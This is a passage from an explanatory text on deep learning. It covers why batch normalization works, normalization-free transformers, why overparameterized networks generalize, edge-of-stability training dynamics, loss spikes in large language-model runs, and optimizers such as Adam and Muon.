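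Their paper also made a weaker claim, that batch normalization puts the starting weights closer to a good solution. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, found a counterexample with one neuron and three training examples. They started the neuron at its best possible weights, 1 and 3. The claim implies that those weights must also be best after normalization, but the slope of the loss there isn't zero. Their title goes further than the counterexample, which shows only that the claim isn't always true. The noise experiment and the bound above don't depend on this claim.

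Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, attributed the benefit to larger learning rates. They found that in deep networks without normalization, a large step can make activations grow out of control from layer to layer, and that batch normalization prevents this by resetting them at each layer. This fits the Inception table, where most of the speed-up came with the higher learning rate. It is also compatible with the smoothness explanation, since a smoother loss could be why larger steps are safe. Wei, Stokes and Schwab (2019), in *Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization*, connected the two explanations by calculating how much batch normalization flattens the loss and using that to predict the largest usable learning rate. Their experiments supported the prediction.

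In *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018), Sanjeev Arora, Zhiyuan Li and Kaifeng Lyu studied how batch normalization adjusts the learning rate automatically. They started from the fact that doubling the weights that feed a normalized activation doesn't change the network's output. Since the loss doesn't depend on the length of the weight vector, the gradient is always at right angles to the vector, and every step makes it longer. A longer vector has smaller gradients and also turns less for a step of a given size. The effective learning rate therefore falls with the square of the length, so a step that is too big makes the next ones smaller. For example, if the length is 3 and a step of 4 goes off at a right angle, the new length is 5, and the effective learning rate falls to 9/25 of what it was.

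The smoothness account has also been challenged. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports experiments that computed each step from the whole training set instead of small batches, and found no evidence that batch normalization made the loss smoother along the path that training took. By contrast, *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that normalization can reduce the sharpness of the loss by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of normalization layers. The two results can both be right, because a proof about the sharpest places in the loss landscape needn't describe the path that gradient descent takes through it. How fast a network trains depends on that path, so the proof doesn't settle the dispute.

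### Transformers without normalization

Nearly all language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. Transformers mostly use a related method called layer normalization, which computes the mean and standard deviation over the activations for a single token (a word or piece of a word), without using the rest of the batch. A version called RMSNorm needs less computation because it doesn't subtract the mean. For years, builders treated some kind of normalization layer as indispensable.

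Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, a group that included LeCun, showed that transformers can do without. They had plotted the outputs of layer normalization against its inputs in three trained networks and noticed that the points often formed an S. About 99% of the values lay on the nearly straight middle part, and the few extreme ones ended up much closer to the rest. A standard function called tanh has the same shape, so they replaced each normalization layer with

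y = γ × tanh(αx) + β

where α is one more trained parameter. With α at 0.5, tanh turns an activation of 1 into 0.46, 2 into 0.76, and 50 into almost exactly 1. The formula has no mean and no standard deviation in it.

An image transformer scored 82.5% on ImageNet with this function and 82.3% with layer normalization. Zhu and colleagues also trained LLaMA language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. At 70 billion parameters, the final loss was 1.45 with either method. When the group removed tanh and kept only the multiplication by α, the image transformers stopped training partway through. The group suggested that normalization layers are important because they squash extreme values.

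This is more evidence against the 2015 explanation, since the new layer doesn't fix the mean or spread of the next layer's inputs. Some normalization remains, though. During training, α closely followed 1 divided by the standard deviation of the activations, so gradient descent had learned a rough version of step 3 above. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) also derives the tanh layer from RMSNorm. Most of this evidence concerns layer normalization. In preliminary tests, the tanh layer didn't work well as a replacement for batch normalization in ResNets, a classic type of image network, so the two kinds of normalization may help for partly different reasons.

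Later work has also complicated the squashing explanation. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried many S-shaped functions and found one, based on the bell curve, that raised the image score to 82.8% and tied with layer normalization on a small language model. Their networks fit the training data slightly worse than normalized ones but did better on new data. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) found that the effect depends on the amount of training data. In a language model with 64 million parameters, the tanh layer improved the loss on new text by 27.3% after training on 1 million tokens but worsened it by 18.8% after training on 118 million.

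That is hard to reconcile with the LLaMA results, which used far more data. Tuning may partly explain the difference, because Zhu and colleagues adjusted the starting value of α for their language models, and Verma found that raising α shrank the penalty. In *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026) call the tanh layer fragile in deep networks and say normalization before each layer is still the default for large language models.

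Researchers can also remove layer normalization from a model after training. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports doing this for GPT-2 models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. This suggests that the layer matters more for training than for what the finished model computes.

### What the wrong explanation cost

The failed explanation did little harm to builders. With batch normalization, Inception reached its old accuracy in a fraction of the steps, whether or not anyone knew why. In July 2025 ICML gave Ioffe and Szegedy its Test of Time award, and Ioffe called his talk *Batch Normalization: the right, the wrong, and the unexpected*. The explanation may even have helped, since they put normalization inside the network because they wanted to hold each layer's inputs steady.

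The mistaken explanation caused more trouble for researchers. Some treated internal covariate shift as an established problem and designed methods to remove it, as in *Normalization Propagation* (2016). Lipton and Steinhardt quote a paper that calls it "well-known" that the shift makes deep networks hard to optimize. They also point out that statisticians already used "covariate shift" for something narrower, a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same. By the time they wrote, a Google Scholar search for the term listed the batch normalization paper first. Eight years after the MIT experiment, the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches that batch normalization resolves internal covariate shift. Another course text, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), calls the shift and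 smoothness accounts complementary, which gives the shift account too much credit.

A technique can therefore be reliable even if its inventors are wrong about why it works. But their explanation would have misled anyone who used it to decide what to try next, because it wrongly implies that adding noise after normalization should ruin training and that a layer that never computes a mean has little chance of replacing one that does.

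## Why very large networks do not simply memorize

Most people took an established theory, backed by proofs, to mean that very large networks should do badly on new examples. A network with more parameters than training examples can usually memorize the right answer to every training example, as a student might memorize an answer key and then fail next year's exam. Builders made their networks that large anyway, and the networks did well on new examples.

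### What learning theory led people to expect

Statistical learning theory compares a model's error rate on its training examples, which anyone can measure, with its error rate on new examples. It assumes that every example comes independently from the same source, so its results don't cover distribution shift.

A model that someone picks before seeing any data is unlikely to score well by luck. But if a million models compete for the lowest training error, the winner may well have been lucky. Suppose there are N possible models, listed in advance, and n training examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

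new error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here δ is the chance that the examples drawn are so unrepresentative that the bound fails. With a million models, 50,000 examples and a δ of 1%, the last term is 0.014, so a model that gets 5% of its training examples wrong will get at most 6.4% of new ones wrong. Because of the logarithm, even a trillion models would raise the term to only 0.018.

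Neural networks are far beyond that range. A network with 1.6 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has about 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. The last term is then 19, and theorists call the resulting bound vacuous because it only guarantees an error rate of no more than 1,900%.

Counting models or parameters is a crude way to measure the flexibility, or capacity, of a model class. The formula sin(αx) has one parameter, but with the right α its sign can match any yes-or-no labels on as many suitably placed points as you like. Theorists therefore use better measures. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples for which the class can produce every possible yes-or-no labeling. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best model in the class can match labels chosen by coin flips.

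The practical advice from decades of theory was to use a model "not more expressive than necessary", as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) summarizes it. According to a standard statistics textbook, a model that makes no mistakes on its training examples has fitted noise as well as the real pattern, and "will typically generalize poorly".

The mathematics did not fully support that warning. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data requires limited capacity. A model without that guarantee may still do well on the data people actually have.

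### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much standard image networks could memorize. They replaced the label of every training photograph with a random one, so one frog might be labeled a truck and the next a ship, and trained the networks as usual. Recht was a co-author, and a year later he and Rahimi would ask for simple, controlled experiments of this kind.

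They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. These are the results for two versions of Inception, without any of the usual techniques against overfitting:

| Dataset and labels | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
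| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

When the labels were random, they had no relation to the images, and the networks' accuracy on new photographs was no better than guessing. But the networks still fitted the training labels with the same learning rate and other hyperparameters as before, and training took only modestly longer. The CIFAR-10 networks even fitted random labels for images of pure noise.

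This made the standard bounds useless for such networks. A capacity-based bound depends on the class of models and the number of examples, and both were the same in the two CIFAR-10 runs. The gap between training error and error on new examples was about 90 percentage points with random labels and 14 with true labels. Any valid bound must therefore be at least about 90 points for both runs.

In this experiment, gradient descent found parameters with which the network memorized everything, which counts against the idea that it reaches only a small, simple part of what a network could represent. Regularization techniques, which discourage overfitting by means such as data augmentation or a penalty on large parameters, explain only part of the networks' accuracy. They raised accuracy on new photographs from 85.75% to 89.05% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.80% to 77.84% on ImageNet, but the networks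 were still far better than chance without them. With two of these techniques switched on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels.

When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks again fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set, and their error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of randomized labels. So a network can memorize wrong answers while also learning the real pattern. Language models similarly handle new text well but can also reproduce passages from their training data, as Nguyen notes.

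In the experiment, training reached a low loss about as easily when generalization was impossible, so whatever makes networks easy to train can't be what makes them generalize.

### Error that falls, rises and falls again

If very large models can still generalize, the textbook account of how error changes with model size must be incomplete. In that account, error on new examples first falls as the model becomes able to represent the pattern, then rises as it starts to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) kept enlarging their models past the point where training error reached zero. Error on new examples fell again, an effect they called double descent.

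Two training examples are enough to show why very large networks do not simply memorize. Suppose the true answer is half of feature 1 plus half of feature 2, feature 3 is irrelevant, and the recorded answer for example B is 0.15 too high.

| Example | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | True answer | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.2 |

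The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results. With only feature 1, the best coefficient is 1.1, which fits neither example exactly. With features 1 and 2, the only coefficients that fit both examples are −1 and 2. These are poor estimates of the true values, 0.5 and 0.5, because a difference of only 0.1 in feature 2 between the examples has to account for a difference of 0.2 in the recorded answers.

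With all three features, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit, and the one with the smallest sum of squares is 0.49, 0.51 and 0.15. The third coefficient accounts for the recording error, so the other two are almost right. For a new example with feature 1 equal to 1 and the others 0, the true answer is 0.5, and the three models predict 1.1, −1 and 0.49.

This example is contrived, because feature 3 is zero everywhere except where the error is. But many random features together can have a similar effect. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe an analysis by Peter Bartlett, Andrea Montanari and Alexander Rakhlin, in which the fitted function is the sum of a simple part that predicts well and a spiky part that fits the noise and does little harm elsewhere.

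Belkin and colleagues fitted 10 points with 40 random features and then with 4,000. Both curves went through every point, but the second was smoother, and its coefficients, measured on a common scale, were less than a quarter as large. They also trained on 10,000 handwritten digits using the random features from Rahimi and Recht's prize-winning paper. The error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier was no better than guessing. With more features, the error fell below its lowest value before the peak. For a neural network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, the error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units.

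Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, credits Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues with the best-known study of double descent in deep networks. He reproduces the effect by widening every layer of a ResNet and traces it back to 1989 work by Manfred Opper and colleagues.

Most people had missed this pattern for practical reasons. Random features save computation only when there are far fewer features than examples, so users of Rahimi and Recht's method had little reason to add enough features to pass the peak. People who train neural networks often stop when the error on held-out examples stops falling, which hides the peak.

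### Why training tends to find a simple function

Double descent depends on which model the training procedure selects from the many that fit the training data perfectly. In their experiments with random features, Belkin and colleagues selected the one with the smallest coefficients. In linear models, gradient descent also finds the solution with the smallest coefficients, without being explicitly programmed to.

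Suppose a model with two parameters outputs w₁ + 2w₂, and its one training example has the right answer 5. The pairs (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−95, 50) all fit. The loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and its slope for w₂ is always twice its slope for w₁. If both parameters start at zero, every step therefore moves w₂ twice as far as w₁, and training ends at (1, 2), which has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit. To reach (−95, 50), gradient descent would also have to move in a direction that doesn't change the training output, which it never does.

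Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a linear model, started from zero, finds the solution with the smallest coefficients among those that fit the training data exactly. But they warned against relying too heavily on this to explain why models do well on new data. When they fitted a linear model to images of handwritten digits, it got 1.2% of new digits wrong. Preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6%, even though the overall size of the coefficients grew from about 220 to 390. Small coefficients are therefore at best part of the explanation, even for linear models, where the theory is exact.

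The order in which a network learns may matter too. In the earlier two-layer example, gradient descent learned the multiplier of 100,000 almost at once and made little progress on the multiplier of 1. Such behavior could help when the strong patterns in the data are real and the weak ones are mostly noise, though Rahimi presented it as a defect. Simon and colleagues review evidence that deep linear networks learn the strongest components of a task first, and that ordinary networks often learn simpler functions before complicated ones.

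In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez (2018) looked at the network instead of the training method. Suppose a network multiplies its input by ten parameters, each of which is 0 or 1. Of the 1,024 possible settings, 1,023 produce the simplest possible function, which always outputs zero. Real networks are less extreme, but he argued that simple functions still take up far more of the space of possible parameters than complicated ones. A search for parameters that fit the data is therefore likely to find a simple function first.

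Some evidence for this comes from experiments that don't use gradient descent. Wilson cites a 2022 study by Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues, who drew parameters at random until they found a set with a low loss. The resulting networks generalized about as well as networks trained in the normal way. Although this method is impractical for large models, the result suggests that gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions is helpful but not essential.

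### Is the puzzle already solved?

Wilson thinks that older ideas explain most of this. He writes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". His main example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient of 1 adds 8 to the penalty on x³ and 1,024 on x¹⁰. Given points on a straight line, the polynomial will be close to a straight line, because that fit has the smallest penalty. Given random noise, it will use its high powers to go through every point. A polynomial, which nobody finds mysterious, can therefore memorize noise and still generalize from real patterns.

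He also points to a better bound, which replaces ln N in the formula above with ln(1/P(h)). Here P(h) is a weight given to each model h before seeing the data, and all the weights add up to at most 1. Equal weights give the original formula. If models with shorter descriptions get larger weights, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits in the compressed model, regardless of how many models are possible.

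For 50,000 examples and a δ of 1%, a network that made no training errors and could be compressed to one kilobyte would be guaranteed an error of at most 24% on new examples. Random labels can't be compressed, so recording 50,000 of them from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. A model that reproduces them all needs about that many bits, which puts its bound over 100%. This formula therefore distinguishes the two CIFAR-10 runs, which capacity-based bounds could not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, similarly concludes that an informative bound has to use something beyond the architecture, such as compression or the size of the parameters.

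Such bounds can be fairly tight. Wilson reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues showed, for a network with millions of parameters, that the error on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6% with at least 95% probability.

But the formula gives a number only after someone has trained the network and compressed it. It certifies that a particular network generalizes, without explaining why training produced a compressible one. Wilson himself calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias toward compressible solutions. According to Simon and colleagues, researchers have characterized the bias toward simplicity precisely only in "highly specific settings", and it isn't clear whether the right kind of simplicity is small parameters, a short program or something else.

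Sterkenburg and colleagues have a more basic objection. The classical bound doesn't depend on whether the individual models are simple, so a list of a million very complicated functions has the same guarantee as a list of a million straight lines. In the newer bound, the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and the formula is valid for any choice of weights on the models, however arbitrary. The bound is tight only if the models that fit the data happen to have large weights. That is an assumption about the data, and it can fail, although calling the models "simple" makes it sound like an application of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that the usual simplicity bias suits image classification but not, for example, data in tables.

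Wilson states this assumption openly when he says that real-world data tend to be compressible. He is also right that the random-label experiment didn't refute learning theory, and that suitable mathematics already existed. His argument shows how a huge network can generalize, but it is less successful at explaining why training so reliably produces one that does.

### Bounds for language models

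This is less of a puzzle for many language models, because they have fewer parameters than training tokens. For example, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in the experiments without normalization was trained on 200 billion tokens. But 7 billion parameters are still enough to make a bound based on counting useless for most purposes.

Wilson reports that researchers have adapted the compression bounds to language models with billions of parameters and obtained informative results. They had to account for the fact that tokens in a text depend on one another, and that the loss has no upper limit, since a model can give the actual next token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Some recent bounds get tighter as models get larger, the opposite of what one would expect from counting parameters.

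A bound of this kind guarantees, with a stated probability, that the model's average next-token loss will stay below some number on new text from the same source as the training text. That rules out mere memorization of the training data. It doesn't guarantee that what the model writes is true, or that the model will behave well after post-training or on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Because the bound covers only the average loss, a model could fail disastrously on one prompt in a million with almost no effect on that average.

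### Good theorems, bad advice

By January 2017, builders had a rule of thumb, contrary to the textbook, to make a network large enough to reach zero training loss without effort. Belkin and colleagues cite a tutorial from that month by Ruslan Salakhutdinov for this recommendation. The rule worked, though its users couldn't have derived it from any theory. Someone who followed the textbook would have stopped enlarging the network when the error on new examples began to rise, and so would have missed the larger sizes at which the error falls again.

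This is the strongest case for LeCun's side of the argument. In his own example, the lack of a proof that training would reach the lowest loss was only a reason for doubt. For network size, the accepted reading of the theory was a reason to build smaller networks, and builders made progress by ignoring it. The theorems were correct, but people had mistaken sufficient conditions for success for necessary ones.

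The builders had no good theory for calculating how much better a larger network would perform. They later estimated this by fitting curves to the results of smaller training runs.

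## Learning rates and unstable training runs: from rules of thumb to partial theory

Large training runs often go wrong partway through, usually with a loss spike, a sudden jump in a loss that had been falling smoothly. Most spikes pass within a few steps, but others do lasting damage. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, describes some that lowered benchmark scores almost to the level of random guessing.

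### Going back and trying again

Google presented PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, in 2022. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on efficient training, reports that the loss spiked roughly 20 times during PaLM's training. Each time, the team returned to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it.

Skipping data makes sense if the data are bad, and sometimes they are. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to unusually repetitive text, such as a single token repeated throughout the input. But the Ling team skips the update and then mixes the same data back in later, which would make little sense if the data themselves were harmful. The team thinks spikes come from particular combinations of the data and the state of the optimizer. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients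 into parameter changes, and its state usually includes running averages of past gradients.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually frank account of a loss spike while training a model with 375 billion parameters. A program checked the loss every 30 minutes and restarted training from a recent checkpoint if the loss had stayed too high for ten steps. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Six restarts from step 199,500 got as far as step 199,538, and five of them spiked again almost immediately. The team then restarted from step 196,000, and training passed this point without another spike. Four later restarts at step 199,500 also succeeded, so the fault probably lay at least partly in the earlier parameters or optimizer averages.

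Training soon got stuck again near step 200,520. It restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times and continued only after the team went back to step 200,000. The team made 40 of these longer rollbacks on this model in total.

The team also looked for a useful warning sign but found none. Larger gradients signalled a higher chance of a spike only in the last ten steps before it, when the spike may already have begun. It also wasn't obvious in advance which models would be difficult to train. A 7-billion-parameter model needed 43 rollbacks, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on identical batches needed 13.

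Builders also rely on designs that work for unknown reasons. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested gated layers, which multiply the input by two different matrices, usually apply a nonlinear function to one of the results, and then multiply the two together number by number. A version called SwiGLU lowered the loss on held-out text from 1.677 to 1.636 with the same parameter count and computation. Shazeer offered no explanation, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

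SwiGLU is now standard, and the K2-Horizon models use it. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) says the reasons for its success are still poorly understood and tries to explain them through condition numbers, the quantity Rahimi used to make gradient descent fail.

### Why a learning rate can be too high

Theory has got further with the learning rate. In the one-parameter example from the start, the slope of the loss is 8w − 24, so it rises by 8 whenever w rises by 1. This rate of change of the slope is the curvature. If w is off by some error, the slope is 8 times the error, and one step of gradient descent multiplies the error by

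1 − (8 × learning rate)

With a learning rate of 0.3, that factor is −1.4, so each step overshoots the answer and lands 40% farther from it on the other side. The safe limit of 0.25 is 2 divided by the curvature.

The loss of a network with many parameters has a different curvature in each direction, and the most curved direction limits the learning rate. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. A learning rate of 0.09 works in both directions. With 0.11, each step multiplies the error in the direction with curvature 20 by −1.2, so training diverges even though the error in the other direction shrinks. The paper calls the largest curvature the sharpness.

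### The edge of stability

This suggests measuring the sharpness and keeping the learning rate below 2 divided by it. But training changes the sharpness. In that 2021 paper, Jeremy Cohen and his co-authors found that when they trained an image network with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200. With practical learning rates, it rose only until it reached the limit and then hovered there. At a learning rate of 0.01, for example, it levelled off at around 200. They named this condition the edge of stability.

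According to the standard analysis, these networks were at or just past the point where training should diverge. The loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. When the researchers cut the learning rate partway through, the sharpness started rising again and stopped at the new, higher limit. Learning rates low enough to avoid this behavior make training slow. In one experiment, training took 3,700 steps with such a learning rate and 1,000 with a larger one.

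An example with two parameters is enough to show how training can exceed the sharpness limit without diverging. For the earlier formula y = uvx, with the same loss, (uv − 3)², the sharpness near a solution is 2(u² + v²). With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. If training starts with u at 3.4 and v at 0.9, their product is close to 3, but the sharpness is about 25.

| Step | u | v | uv | Loss |
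|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.40 | 0.90 | 3.06 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 3.41 | 0.96 | 3.27 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 3.41 | 1.21 | 4.13 | 1.28 |
| 11 | 2.76 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 4.88 |
| 14 | 2.66 | 1.32 | 3.51 | 0.26 |
| 17 | 2.55 | 1.13 | 2.88 | 0.01 |

At first the product swings back and forth around 3 with growing errors, as w did at a learning rate of 0.3. But each step also multiplies the gap between u² and v² by 1 − (0.2 × error)². Large errors therefore bring u and v closer together, which lowers the sharpness. The sharpness ends at about 16, below the limit, so the swings die away and the loss recovers from its spike without anyone intervening.

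Something similar happens in real networks. Simon and colleagues credit Alex Damian and others with a general account, in which oscillation in a very curved direction pushes the parameters toward places with less curvature. This push counteracts the sharpness's tendency to rise, and the two balance near the limit.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, used this to predict the course of training. They calculated a smooth path through the middle of the swings rather than following each one. They derived the equation for this path by informal reasoning, not proof, and then compared it with real training runs. It accurately predicted the smoothed loss curves of several kinds of network over long stretches. The loss along the path is also a better measure of progress than the raw loss, because it falls steadily even when the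 raw loss jumps around.

This is a success for theory, but only under narrow conditions. The calculations apply when each step uses the whole training set, whereas builders of large models use small batches. With small batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, though the learning rate still influences it. It is also unclear why the sharpness rises. Simon and colleagues report a proof for networks without nonlinear functions, but no quantitative explanation for realistic ones.

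### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

Training a very large model dozens of times to find the best learning rate is usually too expensive, so builders tune a small model and try to apply the result to the large one. Copying the learning rate unchanged can fail badly. When Yang, Hu and colleagues widened a small image classifier from 256 units per layer to 8,192, its best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten (*Tensor Programs V*, 2022).

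Each unit in a layer computes a sum with one term for every unit in the previous layer, so wider layers produce longer sums. The starting weights are random, so many of the terms cancel, and builders scale the weights to keep the total around 1 at any width. The changes made in training don't cancel in this way, because gradient descent adjusts all the weights to reduce the same loss.

Suppose every input is 1 and one step raises every weight by 0.001. This simplifies Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size so that all parameters move by similar amounts. The unit's output then changes by 0.256 at a width of 256, but by 8.192 at a width of 8,192, which is much larger than the starting total.

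Dividing the learning rate by the width fixes this unit but would be a mistake for the whole network. The word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, don't come from a sum over the width, so they would hardly learn at all in a wide network with such a low learning rate. Yang and colleagues therefore scale the layers separately, in a scheme called maximal update parameterization. With Adam, it makes the learning rate for the hidden and output weights inversely proportional to the width and leaves the rate for the input weights unchanged. It also starts the output weights smaller than usual and changes the formula for attention. Each step then has a similar effect on every layer at any width, and the best setting found on a narrow network is close to the best for a wide one.

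"Tensor Programs V" tested whether hyperparameters tuned on a small model would work on a large one, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The small model had about 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer, and tuning it took 7% of the compute needed to pretrain the large one. With the transferred hyperparameters, the large model reached a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with the original hyperparameters, and it performed about as well as the original GPT-3 model of twice its size.

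The comparison has two flaws, which Yang and colleagues disclose. The model trained with the original hyperparameters mistakenly used a different form of attention. The new model also kept diverging until they trained it with 32-bit numbers, while the other model used 16-bit ones. Their experiment with BERT, an older language model, is cleaner evidence that the scaling matters. When they copied settings from a 13-million-parameter model to BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, training diverged under the usual scheme but reached a loss of 1.683 under the new one, better than the 1.731 from the published settings.

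Some settings don't carry over from small models to large ones, including those that control overfitting, and the best size for the starting weights changes with the number of layers. The theory describes what happens as the width goes to infinity, but the method is useful only because the best learning rate settles at widths where the network is still getting better. If the learning rate and the network's performance settled at the same width, a small model wide enough to tune on would already be as good as the large one. Yang and colleagues could not explain why the learning rate settles before performance does. As a partial explanation, Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few statistics of the network settle early and roughly determine the best hyperparameters.

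The K2-Horizon team used a simpler rule, fitted to small experiments, that made the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the number of active parameters (those the model uses for a given token). Starting from the smallest model's learning rate of 0.0008, the rule gives about 0.00015 for the largest model, and the team used 0.00014.

The team chose its batch size by a rougher method. It started from a figure close to the one DeepSeek had used for a similar amount of training data, and tested a scaled-down version on three small models. Halving the batch size improved the loss on held-out data for two of them and made it slightly worse for the third, so the team halved its starting figure.

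### Rival explanations of loss spikes

A suitable learning rate doesn't prevent every spike, and researchers disagree about the causes. By 2024, proposed causes included abnormal gradients in the embedding layer, long inputs, odd behavior in the attention layers and a false assumption built into Adam. *Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes* (2024) lists these and adds uneven parameter sizes. *Spike No More* (2023) had derived two conditions for avoiding spikes: small parameters within each sub-layer and a strong signal through the shortcut connections. In its experiments, models that met both conditions trained without spikes. Spikes still occur, however, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a two-parameter example much like the one above but leaves open whether the spikes in large runs have the same cause.

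The spikes described in the K2 reports may be related to the learning rate. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an earlier model whose learning rate fell gradually, and the vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40% of training. The later team kept the learning rate at its peak throughout pretraining for five of its six models, and the spikes in those runs continued much longer. The sixth model's learning rate did fall, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of training. This fits the idea that a higher learning rate keeps training closer to instability, but the sixth model was also the smallest and had different training data.

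The best-tested explanation, from *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026), covers one kind of failure, in which a run looks healthy for a long time and then deteriorates permanently. A language model's last layer gives every possible next token a score, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adam tends to push all the scores up or down together. In exact arithmetic this would be harmless, because adding 200 to every score doesn't change the differences.

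Computers round numbers, however. A common 16-bit format can store 1 and 1.25 exactly, but between 128 and 256 it can store only whole numbers. Adding 200 to both scores gives 201 and 201.25, but the computer stores both as 201, so the difference between the two tokens is lost.

Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the precision of the last layer. Lower precision made the failures come sooner, and 32-bit numbers prevented them for as long as the experiments ran. Switching the last layer from Adam to a simpler optimizer also worked, because it stopped the scores from drifting. The explanation also accounts for an older remedy from the PaLM team, a penalty on large scores, which kept the rounding error small. But it may not account for most spikes in large runs, because the models tested had at most 1.4 billion parameters and the researchers raised the learning rates to provoke failures.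 They also found that skipping the batches that triggered brief, recoverable spikes only postponed the next ones.

Rollbacks didn't solve the problem for DeepSeek either. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. The team noticed that spikes always came with extreme values in the expert layers, and that the routing seemed to make these worse. Two remedies worked. One was to route tokens using slightly out-of-date parameters, and the other was to cap the values inside the SwiGLU layers at 10. The team says a full theoretical understanding of them "remains an open question."

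SwiGLU may be part of the problem because it multiplies two numbers together, and when both are large, the result is much larger. *Motif 3* (2026) warns of this effect in gated layers. Its developers nevertheless rejected one remedy that would have directly changed the network's calculations, because they thought the extreme values might be useful.

### Why Adam and Muon do better

Builders know from experience that Adam trains language models better than plain gradient descent, but theory explains only part of this. Cohen and colleagues analyzed RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum (a running average of recent gradients that smooths the steps). They showed that RMSProp adapts its steps to the local curvature and moves toward regions where it can take larger steps. Their experiments used small networks and the whole training set at each step, so they don't show why Adam works better on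 language models.

Muon, a newer optimizer, has replaced Adam for most of the parameters in DeepSeek-V4. It makes each update to a weight matrix about equally strong in every direction, which brings the update's condition number close to 1. This seems to address the problem in Rahimi's demonstration, where gradient descent learned the strong direction but made little progress on the weak one. This explanation of Muon is only plausible so far, as the first explanation of batch normalization was.

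Teams choose optimizers by trying them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a variant of the Muon optimizer that applies Muon separately to each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer. The team gives a theoretical motivation, but the evidence it offers is that the variant performed better, as it also did for the makers of GLM 5 and Kimi K3.

Reports disagree on even basic facts about Muon. The DeepSeek-V4 team found that Muon's main calculation stayed stable with 16-bit arithmetic. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) attributes occasional numerical blow-ups to the same calculation at reduced precision, although the model's pretraining had only one loss spike.

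## Scaling laws: prediction without explanation

Nobody can calculate a large network's final loss from its architecture and data. Builders instead train a series of small networks, fit a curve called a scaling law to their losses, and extend it to the size they have in mind. Since 2020, companies have used scaling laws to divide their budgets between bigger models and more training data. A mistake in the first of these laws led them to make several well-known models much too large.

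### The formula and an example

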